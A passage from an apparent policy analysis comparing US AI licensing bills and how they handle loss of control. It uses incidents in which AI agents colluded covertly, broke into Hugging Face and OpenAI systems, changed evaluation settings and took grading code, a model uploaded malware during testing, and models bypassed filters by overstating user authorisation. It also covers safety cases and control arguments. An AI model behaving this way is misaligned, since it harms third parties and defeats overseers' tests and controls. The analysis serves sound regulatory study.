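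Lawmakers also have to define release. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access that a developer gives mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model. The exception is sensible, because outside testers could not otherwise examine a model before its release. But a developer could stretch it by giving an unapproved model to 50 business customers, asking them for feedback, and calling the arrangement an evaluation, while the customers used the model for their ordinary work.

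Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime", in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill relies on private bodies called independent verification organizations to test or audit developers, rather than having the government run the tests. Of the three bills they compare, it comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023, and it would put into law a practice the Trump administration had already begun.

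Schiff's concerns go well beyond release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) warned in September that researchers and developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He also praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require it. His news release for the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service carried, promises oversight of the most advanced and dangerous "AI development", a phrase broad enough to include work inside a laboratory.

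As Hashim and colleagues describe it, MONITOR appears to require approval only before release, while another bill, the SAFE AI Act, requires tests before internal or external deployment. If so, a developer could keep using a model in-house while its MONITOR application was pending, or without ever applying if it had no plans to sell the model. Monitors inside the company might notice trouble and report it, but that helps with loss of control only if someone can act on what they see.

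### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. On July 19, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

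The break-in quickly became part of the debate in Congress. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on July 23 that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's announcement of the FRONTIER Act, cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape of an advanced system from its developer's testing environment that same week.

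The agents appear to have attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test rather than because a criminal told them to, so the harm came from the models themselves. That makes the incident a good case for comparing license checks at different stages. The comparison depends partly on whether customers could already use the models, but a check at release looks weak either way.

If OpenAI had not yet released the models when the attack took place, the company would not have needed approval under a release rule, because running an evaluation is not a release. The evaluation would not count as deployment under the FRONTIER Act's definition either, even if OpenAI had given an outside company access to run the tests. The regulator might have received no application and had no reason to know that the evaluation was happening.

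If OpenAI had already released the models, a regulator would have examined them earlier and approved them. But the application would have covered the product that customers use, and evidence about one agent working for one customer is a poor guide to how 1,200 agents behave when they find a way to talk to each other. Evaluators also often switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities. A regulator could have foreseen the attack only if it had asked how the models behave in large groups, with fewer safeguards, when they have a reason to break the rules.

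A checkpoint before internal deployment seems like the obvious remedy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for more examination of models "before they are deployed, both internally and externally". They complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act takes the same approach, with government evaluators inside the companies.

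But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a checkpoint before internal deployment would have come too late unless the law counted testing as deployment. That rule would be circular, because developers would need permission to run the tests whose results the regulator needs to decide whether to permit internal use. Regulating how developers test would avoid this problem. A license could require them to run dangerous evaluations on computers with no route to the internet, watch for communication between agents, and have staff ready to stop the run. These conditions would apply from the day the company received its license, whatever stage its latest model had reached.

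The FRONTIER Act would have given officials and verifiers some information about the problem without making OpenAI wait for permission. OpenAI would almost certainly fall into the top tier, so its verifier could have asked for records of the evaluation at any time, and the company would have had to report a loss of control afterward. The bill requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, but it leaves that decision to the developer. The Commerce Department could suspend internal use only in an emergency.

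### Choosing between checkpoints

A licensing check before training is the only one that comes before every action the model could take. This matters because modern models do more than read text during training. In reinforcement learning, developers often let a model write and run code, use software tools and try thousands of approaches to a task. A model can look for a way out of its environment at this stage, before any employee has used it for work. But regulators would have no finished model to examine, so they would have to rely partly on the developer's experience with earlier ones.

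The table compares the checkpoints by the harm they could prevent. Its last column assumes that the law does not count an evaluation as internal deployment.

| Permission needed before | Misuse by outsiders | Harm from the model inside the company | Effect on an incident like the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Blocks it by stopping the model from existing, but on the basis of forecasts | Comes early enough, with little direct evidence | Could require secure testing arrangements in advance |
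| Internal deployment | Comes early enough, and allows tests of the model | Covers work by staff and agents, but not training or testing | Comes too late |
| Release | Comes early enough unless someone steals the weights, and allows the fullest tests | Comes too late | Comes too late, or covers a different setting |

Requiring permission at every stage in the table would be impractical, even for a cautious legislature, because developers do not take one model through the stages in order. They train many experimental versions, save copies along the way, and use some of them for a few days before replacing them. If each version needed permission before anyone in the company could use it, the regulator would face a stream of applications for models that no longer existed by the time it answered. Developers might also test less, or later, if every new evaluation meant another wait.

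Combining a company license with approval of particular models would reduce the number of applications. A developer above the compute threshold would apply once, before its first large training run, and would accept continuing conditions on security, testing and internal use. It would need further permission only for steps that greatly increase the possible harm, such as a much larger training run, giving agents control of the company's research computers, or releasing a model to the public. Regulators could then examine the finished model for misuse risks before its release, while the license conditions would already cover agents inside the company. The main difficulty would be defining those steps precisely, because a developer can expand its agents' access gradually without any single change looking large enough to require an application.

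## What the licensing body may refuse, require and withdraw

A developer must apply at a set checkpoint, but officials can refuse the application over loss of control only if the statute's grounds for refusal cover it.

Whether a bill creates a license depends on the powers it grants. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). Hawley and Blumenthal followed in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938 (U.S. Congress, 2025). A third bill is the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act. None of the three expressly makes a developer wait for approval, so none creates a license in the strict sense.

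| | Romney bill | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty before release | Run a government-designed evaluation and give notice | Take part in government testing and hand over what the testers request | Publish a transparency report; large developers also register |
| Power to refuse | Officials may prohibit a release after a review | Only if the developer does not take part | None in ordinary circumstances |
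| Power to attach conditions | None stated | Recommendations only | An emergency order may allow use only with stated safeguards |
| Power to suspend or withdraw | None stated once a model is out | None based on test results | Emergency orders against development, internal use or deployment |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, and up to 10 years in prison if the violation is willful |

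### The Romney bill's five risks

The Romney bill would set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a company would run an evaluation designed by the Office and submit the results. The Office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The review would cover only these risks, and the bill forbids the Office to require evaluations for any others. The Office could study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, but only to report on them to Congress.

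The sponsors intended this. Their announcement, Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes a bill that deals "exclusively" with those five threats. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, welcomed it on ARI's behalf as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). The bill never mentions misalignment, but two provisions give his reading some support. The clause on prohibiting a deployment does not require that a human attacker be behind the cyber risk, and the definition of adversarial testing includes "undesirable system behaviors" if they relate to one of the five risks. However, the evaluation compares the model with a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without the model, so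 it tests how much the model helps an attacker.

The Office's veto is also weaker than a license. The bill does not require a company to hold its model back during a review, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation. If the Office never opens a review, the company may deploy the model. Because the Office can act only on a notice from someone "seeking to deploy" a model, it has no stated power to withdraw one that proves harmful after deployment.

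Before release, developers would have to follow standards for adversarial testing during training, again only for the five risks. But the bill covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States". A company that kept a model for its own research could argue that the bill did not cover that model.

Romney introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists it as defunct.

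### Loss of control in S. 2938

S. 2938 defines loss of control, the problem that the Romney bill left out. A "loss-of-control scenario" is any of seven situations, including an AI system changing its safety constraints without authorization, pursuing goals its operators did not intend, or subverting a shutdown mechanism. "Scheming behavior" means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding what the system can do. A model that deliberately scores low on a test to avoid restrictions would fit that definition.

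The Energy Department would run a testing program to collect data on how likely such incidents are, and on risks such as weaponization by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, including model weights and training data. The duty would begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, so the department could examine a model that nobody outside the company had used.

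The bill resembles a licensing law in that nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, but the duties are only to take part in the testing and to cooperate. A developer whose model failed every test would receive a formal report, perhaps with recommended containment measures, and could then release the model. Because the bill does not define participation, a determined Energy Secretary might insist that a company had not taken part until the testers were finished. That could delay a release, but the Secretary still could not block it because of a bad result.

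The definition would need to be narrowed before anyone used it to refuse a license. Only one of the seven situations mentions harm. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French has behaved "contrary to its instruction", and so has every model on the market at some point. A definition this broad is fine for collecting data, but as a ground for refusal it would let officials reject any application they liked.

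Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The two senators' 2023 framework had opened with licensing, but the bill puts testing first and leaves the decision about licenses for later. It had not received a vote by mid-September 2026, when the senators pressed congressional leaders for one and cited "rogue AI agent swarms", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the November election. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on the Hawley bill, Kennedy's bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

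### Evading control in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The rule is close to neutral between misuse and loss of control, since the government's powers are the same whether the danger comes from a terrorist or from the model.

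The size of the required harm is a bigger obstacle than the list. Suppose AI agents that have escaped their developer lock the records of several hospitals, causing $400 million in damage and seriously injuring 12 patients. That would fall below both thresholds, so the Commerce Secretary could act only by showing that something much worse was likely to follow.

The bill sets a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for stopping a model. A developer must report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department can then order a new assessment of a top-tier developer's precautions. But the Secretary can stop the model only after finding an "imminent" catastrophic risk, so officials could learn of repeated losses of control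 and still lack the authority to stop it.

The information might not reach them if the company kept quiet. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, points out that anyone can use the reporting channel, but that the bill drops the whistleblower protections in the earlier Great American AI Act.

When the Secretary has grounds to act, a provisional order can suspend training, internal use or release, and it can take effect immediately if the danger is too imminent to give notice. The order can also be partial. For example, the Secretary could forbid internal use except on computers with no internet connection, which amounts to a license condition. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also applies to modified versions of the model and to new models that the company trains largely on the original model's outputs.

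These orders expire quickly. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The government must therefore justify stopping a developer and do so again every 90 days, whereas a license would require the developer to wait until it could show that it controlled its model.

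The only real license in the bill is for the private verifiers who assess the largest developers. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary must find that it meets certain conditions, including independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the license on certain grounds, such as technology having made the verifier's methods obsolete. The bill lists no grounds for refusal or withdrawal that apply to developers.

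The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use other powers for that purpose, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in 2026. A statute with narrow grounds can therefore leave the government with less power than it had before. Hashim (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* about a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. He says the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

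### One escape under all three bills

Suppose a developer trains a model that refuses every weapons request its testers can devise and gives a novice no more help with a pathogen or a cyberattack than a search engine would. During a later evaluation, 300 copies of the model working as agents break into a poorly protected server, use it to reach the internet, and spend a day inside another company's network looking for information about the evaluation. They cause $2 million in damage and injure nobody. The developer wants to keep using the model in-house and release it in two months.

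Under the Romney bill, nobody could stop the in-house use, because deployment means giving access to someone outside the company. Whether the Office could block the release would depend on the meaning of "cyber". The Office could argue that a model whose agents break into networks poses a cyber risk in the ordinary sense. The developer would reply that the bill measures risk by what a person gains from the model, and that nobody gained anything. The Office's argument is respectable, but the Office would also have to show a risk to national security, which is hard to do with one day's intrusion and $2 million in damage. If the agents had instead left through a connection that staff forgot to close, and had quietly rented cloud servers on the developer's own account, the Office would probably have no case, because there would have been no cyberattack.

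S. 2938 clearly covers the escape, since the agents operated beyond the scope their developer intended. The Energy Department could obtain the weights, try to reproduce the escape and recommend better containment, but the developer could ignore the recommendations and release the model on schedule.

The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours and, for a company in the top tier, possibly a new assessment. An emergency order is possible even though the damage was small, because the test is what could happen next, and the same agents might have reached a power company. But the developer would secure the server and argue that the danger was no longer imminent. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk stops being imminent, even if nobody yet understands why the agents broke out.

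An official who could refuse a license because a model was not controllable would have an easier job. The official could withhold permission until the developer explained the escape and showed that its staff would catch the next one. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the act, pushed to add language on containment after the Hugging Face break-in.

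### The proposals of late 2026

By September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill but had not published a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of a draft that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

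The definition of "unsafe" would determine how much of this applied to loss of control. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text followed his description, it would be narrower than the Romney bill, which also included cyber risks. The September letter from ARI and its allies also urged senators to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

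A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Capability is easier to show than imminence, so Homeland Security might be able to act earlier than the Commerce Department could under the FRONTIER Act. But even with the power to shut systems down, officials would still have to find the danger themselves.

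The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from December, comes closest to making control a legal requirement. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". That requirement applies to how a company develops AI, so officials could enforce it during training without having to show that anyone might misuse the result. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

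Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so its grounds for refusal would matter in every application rather than only in emergencies.

### Whether an agency could stretch a law about misuse

If Congress passed a licensing law that covered only misuse, the agency might later want to require evidence that developers can control their systems as well. It could no longer rely on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" standards.

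A judge would probably conclude that misuse requires somebody to misuse the model. The Romney bill would have been even harder for the agency, because it expressly forbids requiring evaluations for other risks. An agency would have lost that argument under *Chevron* too.

The major questions doctrine is a second obstacle. When an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance, the Supreme Court looks for clear authorization from Congress. It did so in 2022, when it rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal.

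*FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) shows how this can defeat a claim that fits the words of a statute. In 1996 the FDA asserted authority over cigarettes because the law defined drugs to include products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and nicotine does affect the body. The Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no such authority, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority reasoned that if the drug law applied, the FDA would have to ban them. The Court did not believe that Congress had delegated so large a decision "in so cryptic a fashion". Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, nine years later. An AI agency that lost a similar case might wait as long for Congress to act, and the models would change every few months in the meantime.

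One part of the comparison favors an AI agency. The FDA was claiming authority over an industry it had never regulated, whereas a licensing body would already be dealing with the same companies and models. A court might uphold a modest new condition on a release license. The agency would be far more likely to lose in court if it used a law about release to stop a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer's lawyers would also cite bills like S. 2938 as proof that members of Congress know how to write "loss of control" when they mean it, although judges usually give little weight to bills that never passed.

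Two US Supreme Court decisions from the same day in January 2022 show how broad statutory grounds can help a rule survive in court. The Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested for it, because a law about workplace hazards did not clearly cover a danger people face everywhere. But it let a vaccination rule stand for health workers at facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money, because the statute behind that rule allowed conditions in the interest of patients' health and safety.

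The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for giving a licensing body broad grounds for refusal. It forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license a reactor if doing so would be "inimical" to the common defense and security or to public health and safety. The commission can therefore consider both the theft of nuclear material and a meltdown, which are roughly the nuclear equivalents of misuse and loss of control. It can also revoke a license over facts that would have justified refusing it. An AI statute with similar wording would cover both risks without a strained reading.

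### If nobody can control a model, nobody can secure it

An agency whose statute covers only misuse would still have one good argument for examining whether a developer can control its model, because safeguards against misuse depend partly on that control. A developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, but it has less reason to trust those refusals if the model ignores other instructions when working as an agent. Many safeguards also run on the developer's computers, where software checks for dangerous requests. If a copy of the model leaves those computers, the software stays behind, and a criminal who finds the copy can use it freely.

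This argument is sound but limited. Under a misuse-only law, officials could reasonably request records of past escapes, tests of whether a model can copy its own weights, and proof that staff can shut down a runaway agent, because all of these bear on whether a dangerous capability could reach a criminal.

But a developer can sometimes prevent misuse without controlling the model. A separate filter that blocks every answer about growing pathogens works whether or not the model behind it is trustworthy. A developer with a good filter and tight security could show that outsiders cannot misuse its model. The agency would have to approve it even if the model's agents had been tampering with the company's safety research, because that isn't misuse by outsiders. The argument also gives officials no say over months of internal use if the law takes effect only at release. And it fails if the statute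 contains a limit like the Romney bill's. A court might also worry that the argument would extend too far, because almost any fact about a model has some bearing on how a criminal might use it.

### The First Amendment objection

Requiring a company to get a license before publishing software looks like a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech.

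Courts have treated some software as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

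The usual reply is that the government may regulate what software does even if the software is also speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. The reply is stronger for model weights than for source code, because weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an explanation of anything. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech. It is also unclear whether the law protects what a model writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

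The First Amendment objection is stronger if officials refuse a license because a model would explain how to make a nerve agent, since the developer can argue that they are censoring information. It is weaker if they refuse because the model's agents break into computers or disable monitoring, which is conduct. Refusals based on loss of control are therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment than refusals based on misuse, although loss of control is harder to read into a statute that doesn't mention it.

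The strength of a free-speech challenge also depends on the checkpoint. A rule that stops a researcher from publishing weights most resembles Bernstein's case. Requiring permission before training regulates the operation of a data center, which few people would call speech. A developer could still argue that this restricts the means of producing speech, since the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. But that tax fell only on publications, and mostly on a few large ones, whereas a control requirement would apply because of what the models can do.

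If courts treated an AI license as a restraint on speech, its procedures would have to be fast. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed time for the decision, a prompt ruling by a judge, and a burden of proof on the censor. Putting the burden there conflicts with the main purpose of a license, which is to make the developer prove its case. The Romney bill would have allowed 90 days for a review and another 90 for an appeal inside the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary at the hearing, but until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional claims.

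The Court has been more lenient when a permit has nothing to do with the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it did not apply all of the *Freedman* requirements to a permit rule for large events in parks, and it upheld the rule because its standards were definite enough for a court to check. A judge could check a ground such as "the developer's staff could not stop the agents during testing" much more easily than one such as "unacceptably dangerous." The vaguer ground would also make it easier for officials to punish a company they disliked.

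## Evidence that a finished model can be controlled

Even if a statute set clear grounds for refusing a license, officials would need evidence to decide whether those grounds applied to a particular model. Developers already produce most of what an application could contain: test results, records of how the model behaved when their own staff used it, descriptions of safeguards, and reports from outside testers. They publish part of this in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. A licensing body would have to judge how much the evidence proves, which is harder for loss of control than for misuse.

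### Misuse tests and controllability tests

To test for misuse, evaluators can give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then have biologists grade both groups' plans for growing a pathogen. The evaluators know before they start what counts as success, and the result is the difference between the two groups' scores.

The scores can still be hard to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic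 decided the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. A licensing body could avoid this problem by setting the passing score before the trial.

Safeguards need separate tests. Anthropic offers the same model in two forms: Fable, with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, with looser ones for vetted customers. In its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The safety of a general release therefore depends heavily on the filters, which work only when they are turned on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse. To detect such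 lapses, officials would want operating records as well as test results.

Controllability testers have to answer the broader question of whether a model will act as intended, and stop when told to, in situations nobody has tried. They have no single task to set and no obvious comparison group. They can build situations designed to elicit misbehavior, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues did in simulations published in July 2026, where frontier models covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. One such result proves that a failure is possible, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of control, because the testers may not have thought of the situation that would have caused trouble.

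Misuse testing is also open-ended, because criminals keep inventing new ways around safeguards, but misuse testers know which outcome to look for. In a controllability test, the harmful action may be one that nobody expected.

### Arguments in a safety case

A safety case, the structured argument mentioned earlier, is meant to explain why test results make a model safe, which a list of the results does not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

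*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the safety case to AI. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. It first describes the whole system, including the monitoring software and staff, and the setting in which the system will run. It then lists outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Finally, it divides the system into parts and estimates the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together. The method applies to internal deployment as well as release.

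Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI is safe into four kinds, which they illustrate by comparing the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. Someone could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference).

| Argument | Claim about the model | Evidence an applicant could submit | How the argument could fail |
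|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | It fails at simpler versions of dangerous tasks, even after training on examples of how to do them | New tools or more training supply the missing ability |
| Control | It could not cause one under the developer's restrictions | Expert attackers cannot get past the isolation and monitoring | The model finds a route that the attackers missed |
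| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but would not | It behaves as intended in a wide range of tests | Real use brings rare inputs or conditions unlike the tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser has been right on questions that people can check | The adviser is wrong, or dishonest, where people cannot check |

The inability argument is the easiest to make, but it fails as models become more capable. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues could still write that AI systems seemed incapable of escaping to an unmonitored server or surviving on the internet by themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. The developer of such a model can't argue that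 it would be harmless without restrictions. It has to rely mostly on arguments about control and trustworthiness, and Clymer and colleagues expected that solid trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would need fundamental advances in research.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. To argue that a jet engine is safe, engineers cite both its test results and the design decisions that made failure less likely, and they keep updating the argument for as long as the engine is in service. AI safety cases mostly argue that developers tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can produce "paper safety", documents that confirm what a company had already decided. Their criticism suggests that a license application should also include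 records of how the developer trained the model and why.

A licensing body that reads only the applicant's argument may not notice what it omits. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against the model, so that officials hear both sides, as a court would. They took the idea from the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case was supposed to replace the safety case rather than accompany it, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. Even if they are right about the history, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that AI regulators would benefit from an outside critic. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which saw some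 non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### Assessments of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would take harmful actions on their own. It judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible, and presented the report as an account of the existing risk rather than a safety case. This matters for licensing because a company can describe a risk honestly without showing that it is acceptable.

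Claude Mythos 5 is a good test of how much a regulator can learn from alignment assessments, which test for behavior such as deception and cooperation with misuse. When Anthropic announced the model in June 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. On July 30 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

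Anthropic describes the Mythos 5 incident as the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran it from points during the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

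Anthropic concluded that the model had pursued its task recklessly and read the evidence with bias. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. The company had seen milder recklessness and bias before, but its pre-release tests had not shown how severe they were. A developer could have submitted the June assessment with a license application in good faith, and officials would have had little reason to refuse. However, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic calculates that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. A safety case for the product that customers use might therefore have been sound, even though one for the company's own testing would not have been.

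Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what an application about loss of control might look like. Most of its eight claims fit the categories of Clymer and colleagues. The inability argument is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. The trustworthiness arguments are that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm, and the control arguments are that safeguards would probably limit the damage. The other claims are that the company has considered enough kinds of threat and that the risk of somebody deliberately training a model to be misaligned is low.

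The report rates it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere. This rating rests on four supporting claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The four could together justify the stronger rating if they are independent, but officials would have to check that they do not share a mistake. One of them is the alignment assessment, the kind of evidence that had given no warning about Mythos 5. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

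Anthropic also reported how Mythos 5.1, released in September, behaved when the company's staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Data like this is more useful than most test results because it comes from real work, and a licensing body could routinely ask for it.

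OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior. That rate may still be too high, so a regulator would need to know how many flags there were and what each one involved. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, which weakens the case that Astra can be controlled, even though the case for trusting it is stronger.

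OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials, each typical of the tasks the model will do in real use, and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

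(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. Even if none of OpenAI's 54,000 tasks had produced a flag, that would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 18,000.

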